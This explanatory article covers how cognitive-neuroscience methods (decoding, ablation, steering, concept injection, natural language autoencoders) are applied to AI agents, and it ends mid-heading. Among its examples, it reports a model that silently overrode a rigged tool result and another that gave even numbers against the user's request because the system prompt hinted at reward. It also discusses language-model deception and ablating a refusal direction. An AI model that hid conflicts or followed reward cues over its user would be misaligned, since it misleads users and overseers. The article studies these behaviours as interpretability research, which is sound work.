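# Studying AI agents with the methods of cognitive neuroscience: how internal representations change with experience

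## What does it mean to study an AI agent as neuroscientists study a brain?

Cognitive neuroscience explains what people and animals can do by what happens in their brains. Researchers record neurons while a rat runs a maze or a volunteer reads a sentence, work out what information the activity carries, and silence or stimulate a region to see which behaviour changes. Some AI researchers now study AI agents in the same way. They record an agent's internal activity during a task, interfere with that activity, and repeat the measurements as the agent gains experience, to find out what the experience changed.

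An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps and observes the result of each action before it chooses the next. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. It might steer a character through a game, for example, and training makes the actions that led to reward (a numerical score) more likely. A language-model agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a network trained to continue text. An ordinary program, which engineers call the harness, assembles the text the model receives, runs the tools it calls and feeds back the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as agentic LLM = LLM + harness. Experience can be stored in either part, so anyone who wants to measure change has to consider both.

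The network itself is a long calculation. An input, such as an image or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. In a simple network each internal unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function $g$:

$$a = g(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$$

The result $a$ is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to later units. The network learns the weights $w$ during training, and they stay fixed in ordinary use, whereas the activations differ for every input. Very loosely, weights correspond to the strengths of the connections between neurons, and activations to their firing.

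A representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about something, such as a location or a goal. Researchers have long disagreed about how to use the word. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares its use in philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science, starts from a state inside an agent that has content or stands in for something, which could be part of the surroundings, another internal state, or something imaginary like a unicorn. It uses the neutral term "internal state" for whatever a researcher has measured, which may or may not turn out to be a representation. For example, a researcher might be able to predict an agent's position on a map from a few hundred of its activations. The network then contains that information, but the agent's choices may not depend on it. Finding out whether they do requires an experiment that disturbs those activations.

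### What a score leaves open

Researchers usually evaluate a reinforcement-learning agent by its reward curve, a plot of average reward against training time, and a language-model agent by the share of test tasks it completes. Both measures show how well the agent performs but very little about how it does the tasks.

Two agents that collect food in a simulated field can earn the same reward in different ways. One might remember where it found food and return there, while the other sweeps the field in a fixed pattern that happens to pass those places. Their rewards differ only once somebody moves the food or puts a wall across the sweep. Researchers could not have predicted this difference from the earlier scores, because both methods suited the fields used to measure them.

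*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He et al., 2024) discusses a real example from image classifiers. Networks trained to name the objects in photographs did this well, but tests that set shape against texture found that they relied heavily on texture, such as the look of fur or skin. Many people had assumed that the networks had learned the objects' shapes, but texture was enough to score well, so nothing in training had pushed the networks towards shape.

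The proposed remedy is to analyse behaviour and internal activity together. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) propose this approach for agents that forage in a simulated landscape. They add that, in neuroscience, studying activity without behaviour often fails to explain a computation too.

In a study of this kind, the researcher first lets the agent work and logs every observation, action and activation. The researcher then uses the behaviour alone to mark where the agent's strategy changes, for instance from wandering to heading straight for a known spot. A decoder, which is a simple model trained to predict a variable from activations, is used to test whether the activations contain information about the spot's location. Next, the researcher intervenes on the network through ablation, which removes the relevant part or its activity, and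 steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activity. After the agent has had more experience, the researcher repeats the measurements on the same reference inputs, a fixed set kept for this purpose.

Repeating the recordings as an agent gains experience shows how its internal representations change, but researchers need to measure its behaviour as well. An agent may start to head straight for food because its activations have begun to encode the food's location, or it may have encoded the location for a long time and only later begun to act on it. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but the recordings differ. An agent's internal response to an input can also change while its behaviour stays the same. Someone who tracked only activations would detect that change but couldn't tell whether it affected what the agent did.

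*Representation Stability in a Minimal Continual Learning Agent* (2026) applies repeated measurement in a minimal form, to an agent with no task. At each scheduled run, the agent takes in new text and updates a stored state that summarises all the text so far, so the experimenters can compare its state across runs. They left out goals to keep changes in representation separate from changes in performance, but this means the agent has no behaviour to which a change in representation could be tied.

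### Marr's three levels

Much of the thinking behind the programme goes back to David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. In 1976, he and Tomaso Poggio argued that an information-processing system needs to be explained at several levels. The most widely used version has three. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level, also called the level of representation, covers how the system represents information and the steps by which it transforms it. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

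Marr illustrated his levels of analysis with a cash register, an example He and colleagues take up. At the computational level, the machine adds. Addition suits a shop because the total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the till, and a customer who buys nothing should pay nothing. At the algorithmic level, the machine might hold prices as decimal digits and carry the one, or hold them in binary. At the level of implementation, it has toothed wheels or transistors. Someone could map every wheel without realizing that the machine adds, and knowing that it adds is not enough to work out which digits it uses.

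He and colleagues also apply the three levels to a harder example, deception by a language model. At the computational level, the questions are what distinguishes deception from error and what purpose the deception serves in the situation. At the algorithmic level, an investigator would look for a representation of what is true, perhaps another of what the listener believes, and the steps that lead from these to a false statement. At the implementation level, the investigator would look for the units and connections that carry out those steps. The answer at each level limits the plausible answers at the others. For example, if no part of the activations distinguishes true statements from false ones, an algorithm that starts from the truth and departs from it becomes less plausible, and the false statement looks more like a mistake.

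He and colleagues propose that people who study artificial networks adopt this framework and the methods that brain researchers have developed at each level. They argue that much of the work so far in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks, is at the level of implementation. They also argue that each level contributes something the others cannot, and that the links between levels rule out explanations that a single level could not rule out by itself.

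Vilas and colleagues make a similar argument in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024). They too want the levels of analysis to constrain one another, and they point out that cognitive neuroscience has often neglected the computational level that Marr and Poggio insisted on. They also report that the field has never settled whether to break a behaviour into its parts before looking for neural mechanisms or afterwards. AI researchers who adopt the field's methods face the same question. Both works are arguments about how to do research, and neither shows that a given network contains a simple algorithm to be found.

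### Studying the agent, not the brain

An older and larger research programme, easily confused with this one, uses artificial networks as models of the brain. Researchers in that programme show the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person in a scanner, and test how well the network's activations predict the recorded brain activity. The result is often a single number, called the brain score.

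*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) explains how such a score can mislead. Language models trained only on written text predicted activity in brain regions that process the sounds of speech. They could do this because they carried information about how many letters a word has, and words with more letters tend to have more sounds, which the auditory cortex tracks. When Toneva's group located the information about word length inside a model and disrupted it, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. She concludes that neuroscientists should treat language models as they treat mice or fruit flies, as complicated organisms that nobody designed to test a theory and that researchers must perturb to understand.

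In the laboratory this resembles the study of agents very closely, but Toneva wants to learn about the human brain, so she has to establish that the network and the brain are alike. A researcher who decodes an agent's goals from its activations does not need that likeness. In *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI*, Momennejad (2022) separates three aims that people in these fields tend to conflate: human-like behaviour, plausibility as an account of the brain, and the solution of engineering problems. She warns that success at one does not guarantee success at the others. On her scheme, a decoder or an ablation can be a good tool for studying an agent even if the agent is not a model of the brain.

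Neuroscientists can also use artificial networks to test their own methods. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) observes that neuroscientists have little empirical evidence that their common analysis tools find what they should, and she proposes trying the tools on artificial networks. Researchers who borrow these tools should therefore be cautious about assuming that neuroscience has already validated them.

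### What is easier than with a brain, and what is harder

In a short note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah describes the advantages he has over neuroscientists. A neuroscientist can record from a limited number of neurons, with limited choice over which ones, and only while the probe works and the animal is alive. Olah can record every unit in a network without noise, across millions of inputs, and can return later to the same unchanged units. He also has all the weights, while neuroscientists are still mapping which neurons connect to which, and even a finished map would not show how strong the connections are.

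Interfering with a network is just as easy. Setting a unit to zero takes a line of code, and restoring the old value fully reverses the change, whereas a surgeon cannot undo a brain lesion. One of Olah's examples is a 2020 experiment in which Hilton and colleagues ablated certain features of a game-playing agent, blinding it to one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact.

Laboratories in different countries can also study identical copies of one network and discuss a particular unit by its number. Copying has another use, not on Olah's list, in the study of experience. A researcher can save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one moment of training, and give two copies of that agent different experiences from then on. Any later differences between them come from those experiences or from chance in the later training, because the two copies started out identical, a closer match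 than even identical twins provide.

Some of the advantages Olah described are weaker for large language models. He compared roughly 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain with about a thousand distinct ones in the early layers of an image network, few enough for a person to inspect each one. Large language models have millions of units, too many for a person to inspect individually.

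Another difficulty has no counterpart in a neuroscience laboratory. The weights of many of the most capable models are closed, so outside researchers can observe the text a model returns but not its internal activity. He and colleagues count this barrier among the limits of the comparison with brains. Independent researchers who study internal activity therefore rely mainly on models with public weights, and their findings may or may not hold for closed models.

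A thousand copies of one language model count as a single subject, however many times a researcher measures them, whereas ten rats count as ten because each developed separately. To learn whether a finding holds for a kind of network or only reflects chance in one training run, researchers have to train the network again from different random starting weights. This is routine for small game-playing agents but almost prohibitively expensive for a large language model.

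Researchers also don't agree on what the parts of a network are. A neuroscientist who reports a result from the hippocampus relies on more than a century of anatomy. In a network, the natural part might be a unit, a layer, a group of units or a direction (a line in the space of possible activations along which some property appears to vary). Experiments do not always show which of these is right. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning have taken from each other, describes "localization illusions", in which an intervention wrongly ties a function to a subnetwork. It adds that researchers can sometimes change the same output by editing weights outside the subnetwork they identified.

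### Four places where experience can leave a trace

In an animal, experience changes the brain, a single organ that holds memory, skill and activity. In an AI agent, these are spread out, and experience can leave a trace in four places. The places differ in how long the trace lasts and what a researcher must do to remove it.

| Place | What writes to it | How long the trace lasts | How to remove it |
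|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training | Until further training overwrites it | Load an earlier checkpoint |
| Recurrent state | Every step of a task | Usually until the episode ends | Reset the state to its starting values |
| Context | Each message, action and tool result | Until the session ends or the harness trims the text | Start a fresh session |
| External memory | The agent or its harness, by saving notes or records | Until someone edits or deletes it | Withhold the notes |

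Recurrent state is found mainly in reinforcement-learning agents. A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back into itself at the next step, so an event from a hundred steps ago can still affect what the network does now, even though no weight has changed. Such an agent can learn the layout of a new maze in a single visit and lose all of that knowledge when its state is reset.

Most language models have no state of this sort. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes them as natively stateless, meaning that each call to the model is independent and nothing carries over between sessions unless it is supplied again as input. Within a session, the context serves as memory. It contains all the text the model can read at a given step, including earlier turns and tool results, and in some models it can be millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which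 models process text). To save time, the software keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for text the model has already processed. *AI Meets Brain* treats this cache as the mechanism of working memory. In a standard model, the cache depends only on the weights and the text so far, so a researcher who has both can recompute it, and it needs no row of its own in the table.

External memory stores information that an agent needs to keep after a session ends. The harness looks up relevant records and places them in the context. These records include raw logs and lessons the agent has drawn from earlier attempts. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) compares this to human procedural memory, which underlies skills and habits, but notes the large difference that an agent can directly inspect and edit its own procedural knowledge, while a person cannot. Researchers can also inspect and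 edit these records, so they can read this part of the agent's past without a decoder.

### An agent with a notes file

A worked example shows why the four places need separate treatment. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write the choice of a language-model agent as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $I$ for the standing instructions, $o_t$ for the current observation and $m_t$ for the records the harness has retrieved from memory. The agent's policy, $\pi_\theta$, gives each possible action a probability, and $\sim$ means that the agent draws its action from those probabilities.

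Suppose an agent with frozen weights and a notes file looks after a company's software. On its first day, a user asks it to run the tests. It runs them at once, they fail because the database is off, and it writes a note to start the database before testing. On day sixty, a user makes the same request in the same words. The harness puts the note into the context, and the agent starts the database first. A researcher records the activations just before the agent's first action on each day and finds that they differ. A decoder trained to detect the plan "start the database" detects it on day sixty but not on day one. The agent seems to have learned, and its representation of the task seems to have changed.

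Now the researcher repeats day sixty without the note and keeps everything else as it was on day one. Let $h$ be the activations and $f_\theta$ the computation that produces them. On day one the network computed $h = f_\theta(I, o, \varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty memory. Without the note, it applies the same function to the same inputs, so every unit has the same activation as on day one, and the agent runs into the missing database again. The researcher can also give the note to a fresh copy of the agent that has never worked for the company. That copy computes $f_\theta(I, o, m)$, exactly what the experienced agent computed with the note. The only lasting change from sixty days of work is therefore in the notes, and the network itself is unchanged.

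The activations on day sixty were different, and the difference guided the action, but it lasts only as long as the note stays in the context. Whether the agent changed depends on where one draws its boundary, and *Use and usability* allows that a cognitive system may include parts of its environment. If the agent is the model plus its harness and files, it changed, even though the network did not.

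In this comparison, a new date in the instructions, an updated harness or a file left over from an earlier job counts as a changed input. Because the agent chooses its words partly at random, two runs may produce different text, which then changes the context for everything that follows. Researchers should therefore compare activations on identical text. The test also assumes that the weights stay the same, but a company may replace them without changing the product's name.

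Even with all of that under control, two runs may not match exactly. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different sums. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reports an analysis that attributes most of the variation between identical requests to the load on the server. The load determines how many requests the machine processes in one batch, and the batch size can affect the arithmetic. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which word the model produces when two are almost equally likely. To account for this, researchers can run the same input many times on the same day, measure how much the activations vary, and count a difference between day one and day sixty only if it is larger than that variation.

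## How are an agent's internal states read, switched off and stimulated?

A recording of an agent's internal activity is a table of numbers, with a row for every step and a column for every unit. The table means little until a researcher relates it to something else, such as where the agent was or what it did next. Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings of neurons, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods.

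Decoding and encoding models can show that an agent's internal activity varies with something in the task. Ablation and steering can support the stronger claim that this activity affects what the agent does, because they change it directly.

### Decoding

Many cells in a rat's hippocampus fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its enclosure, so neuroscientists can work out where the rat is from the cells' firing alone. They record the cells while the rat explores, fit a rule that converts firing rates into a location, and test the rule on a part of the recording they didn't use to fit it.

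The procedure for an artificial agent is the same. Suppose an agent forages in a simulated field, and a researcher wants to know whether its activations carry information about the distance to the nearest food. At each step $i$ the researcher logs the activations $h_i$ and the true distance $y_i$. A common decoder is ridge regression, which predicts the distance as a weighted sum of the activations. It chooses the coefficients $\beta$ as follows:

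$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \left[ \sum_i (y_i - \beta^\top h_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2 \right] = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top y$$

In the second form, $H$ is the whole table of activations, $y$ is the list of distances (both with their averages subtracted) and $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum measures the prediction error. The term after it penalises large coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Without a penalty, a decoder with 500 units and only 400 recorded steps could usually fit any list of 400 distances exactly, even an invented one. To predict a category, such as whether food is in view, researchers usually use logistic regression, which can include the same penalty.

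The researcher should score the weighted sum on data that was not used to fit it. For an agent, this means holding out whole episodes, because neighbouring steps are almost identical and a random split would put near-copies of the test data into the training data. A good score on new episodes shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract the information, though the agent may not use it.

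### Checking a decoder with arbitrary labels

A decoder that passes that test can still be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent moves through a building of 200 rooms, half of which contain food. A decoder trained on the agent's activations correctly identifies whether a room contains food on 92% of new visits. The researcher then tosses a coin once for each room to give it a permanent label, heads or tails. A second decoder of the same type, trained on these random labels, still gets 85% right, because the activations differ from room to room and it can learn each room's label separately.

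The first decoder could have learned the food in the same way. Only the difference of 7 percentage points (92 − 85) is evidence that the activations carry information about food beyond which room the agent is in. A stricter test would hold out whole rooms from training. The second decoder would then have no way to predict the coin-toss labels for those rooms, so its accuracy would fall to about 50%.

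Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced this kind of control and called the difference between the real and control scores selectivity. They trained decoders on ELMo, a language model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A linear decoder scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a decoder scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The scores on the real tags alone would not have distinguished the two decoders. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags.

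The control also reversed the ranking of two layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the linear decoder was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that decoders can read a word's identity more easily from the first layer. Two checkpoints of an agent could differ in the same way, so anyone who tracks decoding accuracy over training should run the control at each checkpoint.

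Different ways of scrambling the labels test for different problems. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used small networks that track a running property of a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Its control gave each sequence the labels of another sequence. On the odd-or-even task, decoders trained on these shuffled labels scored about 50%, while those trained on the real labels scored nearly 100%. Memorising shuffled labels doesn't help a decoder on new data, so this control is good at exposing leaks between training and test data. It cannot show how much a decoder can memorise, which Hewitt and Liang's fixed labels measure.

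In agents, the step number is often the easiest shortcut for a decoder, because many variables change steadily over an episode. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this in language models that reason step by step. Its decoders predict whether an internal state from the reasoning will work when patched (copied into another run). States from early in the chain work more often, so a decoder could do well just by telling early states from late ones. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 decoders at the layers in the main analysis beat the shuffled-label control, so they detected something other than position.

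Researchers disagree about how much selectivity proves. The control assumes that a representation cannot contain arbitrary labels, so any success on them must come from the decoder. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its decoding method scored about 74% on random tags, which made it look the least selective of those compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, so a decoder that needs a lot of data or complexity scores worse even if its final accuracy is high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, treats low selectivity as a sign that one cannot tell what the decoder exploited. In the building with 200 rooms, the agent may well represent food, but the experiment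 was too weak to show it.

### Encoding models

A decoder starts from the activity and predicts a variable. An encoding model starts from the variables and predicts the activity. Neuroscientists use such models to describe what a cell responds to, for example by predicting its firing rate from an animal's position, speed and head direction. In an agent, the researcher fits a separate equation for each unit $j$:

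$$h_{ij} = \gamma_{j0} + \gamma_{j1}x_{i1} + \dots + \gamma_{jK}x_{iK} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The $x$ values are the task variables at step $i$, such as the distance to food, the distance to the nearest wall and the last action. The $\gamma$ values are coefficients, which ridge regression can again estimate, and $\varepsilon$ is what the variables don't predict. The usual score is the share of the unit's variance that the model explains on new episodes.

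Suppose only 5 of an agent's 500 units track the distance to food. A decoder can predict the distance almost perfectly from those five, which may suggest that much of the network carries information about food. The encoding models would show that the activity of the other 495 units is unrelated to the distance.

Encoding models also help when two variables are correlated. If the agent always slows down near food, a decoder trained to detect food may be decoding speed instead. The researcher can fit a model of a unit's activity using both variables, refit it without food, and measure how much less variance it explains. If the full model explains 40% of the variance and speed alone explains 38%, food adds only 2 percentage points. This works only if one variable sometimes changes without the other, so the researcher may have to build episodes in which the agent moves slowly with no food nearby.

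The result of an encoding model depends on which variables the researcher includes. A unit that seems to follow the distance to food may actually follow the reward the agent expects, and the researcher cannot discover this from the model if it leaves out expected reward. An encoding model also doesn't show that a unit matters for behaviour, because the researcher has only observed the unit's activity without changing it.

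### Ablation

Neurologists learned a great deal about the brain from people who lost a particular ability after an injury. In the laboratory, researchers can cool a brain region or inject a drug that silences it for a while, and see what the animal can no longer do. The equivalent in a network is ablation. The simplest version sets a unit to zero whenever the network runs:

$$h_j \leftarrow 0$$

Zero may be an odd value for that unit. If its activation normally lies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero removes the information in its ups and downs, but it also shifts the input to every later unit. Mean ablation avoids the shift by holding the unit at its average over $N$ recorded steps:

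$$h_j \leftarrow \bar{h}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{ij}$$

Often the information lies along a direction that involves many units. The researcher can then remove the part of the activations that points that way and leave the rest alone. With $\hat{d}$ as a vector of length one along the direction,

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

If the agent stops returning to food after such a change but still avoids walls, and ablating random units or directions of similar size doesn't have the same effect, the researcher has good evidence that the ablated part contributes to finding food. The evidence is stronger if a different ablation disrupts wall avoidance but leaves foraging intact. This pattern, which neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, makes it unlikely that one task was disrupted only because it is harder and any damage would disrupt it.

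An ablation that leaves behaviour unchanged is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information in several places and the agent can carry on after losing one of them. According to the subtitle of *Refit the Probe*, ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. A researcher can check whether the information is gone by training a new decoder on the ablated activations, as the main title suggests. If the decoder still recovers the information, the ablation didn't remove it, and the unchanged behaviour is little evidence that the agent doesn't need it.

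### Steering

Steering adds activity where ablation removes it. The researcher chooses a direction $d$ and a strength $\alpha$, and adds the product to the activations while the network runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$$

Researchers often find $d$ by recording activations on two sets of inputs that differ in one respect, such as food on the left and food on the right, and subtracting one average from the other. If adding $d$ makes the agent turn right when the food is on the left, then a change along $d$ is enough to alter its choice, at least in those situations. Researchers usually repeat the test at several strengths, both adding and subtracting $d$, and compare the results with those from random vectors of the same length.

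Ablation and steering can both put a network into a state that it never reaches by itself. Suppose that two units respond to walls and always have equal activations, such as 1 and 1 or 3 and 3. If a researcher sets the first to zero, the pair can become 0 and 3, which no input produces. Training adjusted the later layers only for matching pairs, so their response to this one could be almost anything. If the agent then walks into walls, it may have lost information about them, or the unfamiliar pair may have made the later layers malfunction. Mean ablation reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since the pair would still rarely match. Steering carries the same risk when the added vector is large compared with the activations.

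Researchers can lower the risk by replacing a unit's activation with one recorded from the same unit in another episode, instead of setting it to zero, although the combination with the remaining units' activations may still be new. They can also measure how far the altered activations lie from recorded ones, and test whether the agent still performs unrelated tasks normally.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

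In a 1990 experiment, the neuroscientist William Newsome and his colleagues had monkeys watch a cloud of dots, some moving at random and the rest drifting left or right, and report the direction of drift with their eyes. The researchers found cells in area MT, a part of the visual cortex, that responded to particular directions. When they stimulated the cells for rightward motion, the monkeys chose right more often, even if the dots were moving left. Laserson, in *Can Claude Feel An Injected Thought?*, recalls a lecture in which Newsome said he could not find out whether the monkey saw the dots move right or felt its gaze pulled to one side, because there was no way to ask it.

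Experimenters can ask a language model about its own internal states. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used steering to inject concepts into Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. To get a vector for a concept such as bread, he recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about" followed by the word, and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that someone might inject a thought into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials he added the vector at one layer while the model processed the question and wrote its answer, and on control trials he added nothing.

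Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most successful models, reported an injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best strength and the best layer (about two thirds of the way through the network). A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it might have inferred the injection from reading the word in its own answer. The released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. A model with a false-alarm rate of 3% would achieve this only about one time in twenty, so the rate is probably lower than 3%.

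Lindsey also tested whether the injections made the model more inclined to answer yes to any question. They did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. Random vectors had a weaker effect than concept vectors. They had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength used in the main experiments, before the model reported anything, and it then did so on only 9 of 100 trials. At high strengths the model became incoherent.

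In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer with an unrelated word and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When he injected the word's concept into the activations before the forced answer, the model more often claimed to have chosen it deliberately. Injecting the concept after the answer had no similar effect. The model's account of its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text.

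*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the basic test with open models and shows how much the false alarms matter. The table gives the results for three versions of Google's Gemma3-27B.

| Version | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, trained only to continue text | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Model after further training as an assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
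| Assistant with its refusal direction ablated | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model reports injections far more often than the assistant does, but it reports them just as often when nothing has been injected, so its answers don't indicate whether an injection took place. For the third row, the researchers ablated a direction linked to refusing requests. They suspect that training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having internal states. They kept the injections weak in this comparison because the ablated model became incoherent at higher strengths.

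The same work tested published checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, to find when the ability appears in training. False-alarm rates were high in the base model and after training on example answers. They fell to about zero, with a moderate rate of true detections, only after a later stage that trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The ability also appeared when the researchers themselves gave the earlier checkpoint this kind of training, which is much stronger evidence that the training produces the ability than the order of the stages alone.

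They also tested whether detection depends on a single direction. They split the concepts into those the model detected more often and those it detected less often, and took the line between the two groups' average vectors. They divided each concept vector into the part along that line and the rest, then swapped one part or the other with that of a concept from the opposite group. For concepts that the model usually detected, swapping the part along the line cut the detection rate from 66.1% to 39.0%, and swapping the rest cut it to 44.4%. Both parts mattered about equally, so a simple "yes" direction cannot explain the whole effect.

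What the model detects is less clear. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the effect in large open models, which could report that something was wrong but could not reliably identify the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that detection is accurate but questions whether it involves any representation of the model's own state. A model might only be sensitive to irregular activity and report it without representing its own state. The paper also cites a model that other researchers trained to detect steering, which caught 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. Such training may give the model a new skill, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary models.

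The prompt's wording can also distort the measurement. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B was right on 75.2% of trials under one prompt. When the prompt included a document favourable to AI introspection, accuracy fell to 37.9%, largely because false alarms rose to 97%. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested eight open models and found none that detected real interventions better than sham ones. It intervened at layer 16 in every model, but Lindsey's effect was strongest at a particular depth, so the choice of layer may partly explain the negative result. The positive results are reasonably good evidence that injected activity can cause some models to report an anomaly, but they are weak evidence that a model's description of its own states is accurate, and they don't answer Newsome's question about experience.

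### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder produces an open-ended description of an activation, so a researcher doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for, as they must when training a decoder or finding a steering direction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. The autoencoder's descriptions are best treated as hypotheses to test with the other methods.

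The autoencoder has two modules, both of which begin as copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a short text $z$ about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)$$

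Here $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for texts that allow a better reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality as the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

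Guessing the average every time would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the experimenters had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. A separate analysis of how internal features contributed to the output supported this account.

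The descriptions can be fluent but wrong, because training rewards a text for helping to rebuild the activation, and a false text can do that. If the model is processing a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description that names a specific chronicle may help the reconstructor approximate the activation even though the passage never mentions that chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this kind of error, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

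Those checks work because anyone can compare a description with the input text, which isn't possible for a claim about what the model is planning or suspects. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation does not contain, which a weighted sum is much less able to do. Its style comes partly from summaries used early in training, which another Claude model wrote while imagining what a language model would be thinking about. Some of what sounds like a report of thought may therefore be a habit learned from those summaries.

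Steering offers a more direct test. Given the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", Opus 4.6 would normally end the second with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with the related words, rebuilt both versions and used the difference $\Delta$ to steer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

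When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes, although the steering worked only about half the time. The vector may just have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment that avoided this problem, the system prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that brought back odd answers more effectively than a random vector did. The edit contained no odd number, so it must have worked through something other than the answer itself. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers had difficulty reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface.

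The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Agent sessions are often much longer, so an investigator has to choose which moments to read.

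## How can representations recorded at different times be compared?

If a researcher shows an agent the same reference inputs on day one and day sixty and records its activations each time, the result is two tables of activations with one row per input. Every number may differ between the tables. The difference could be trivial, such as all the activations being slightly larger, or it could reflect what the agent learned in between. To summarize the difference in one number, the researcher has to decide which kinds of change should count. The common measures differ mainly in which changes they ignore.

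In the formulas below, $X$ is the first table and $Y$ the second, with $m$ inputs and $n$ units, and the researcher has subtracted each column's average. $\langle X, Y \rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\lVert X \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The simplest measure treats the tables as two long lists of numbers and asks how well they line up:

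$$S_{\text{direct}} = \frac{\langle X, Y \rangle}{\lVert X \rVert \, \lVert Y \rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the tables are identical or one is a scaled-up copy of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It only makes sense if each column represents the same unit in both tables. This is true for two checkpoints of one network but not for two separately trained networks because, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes, their units have no natural correspondence. The measures in the next part avoid this problem by comparing the relations between inputs or by searching for the best match between the two sets of units.

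### Comparing the geometry of responses

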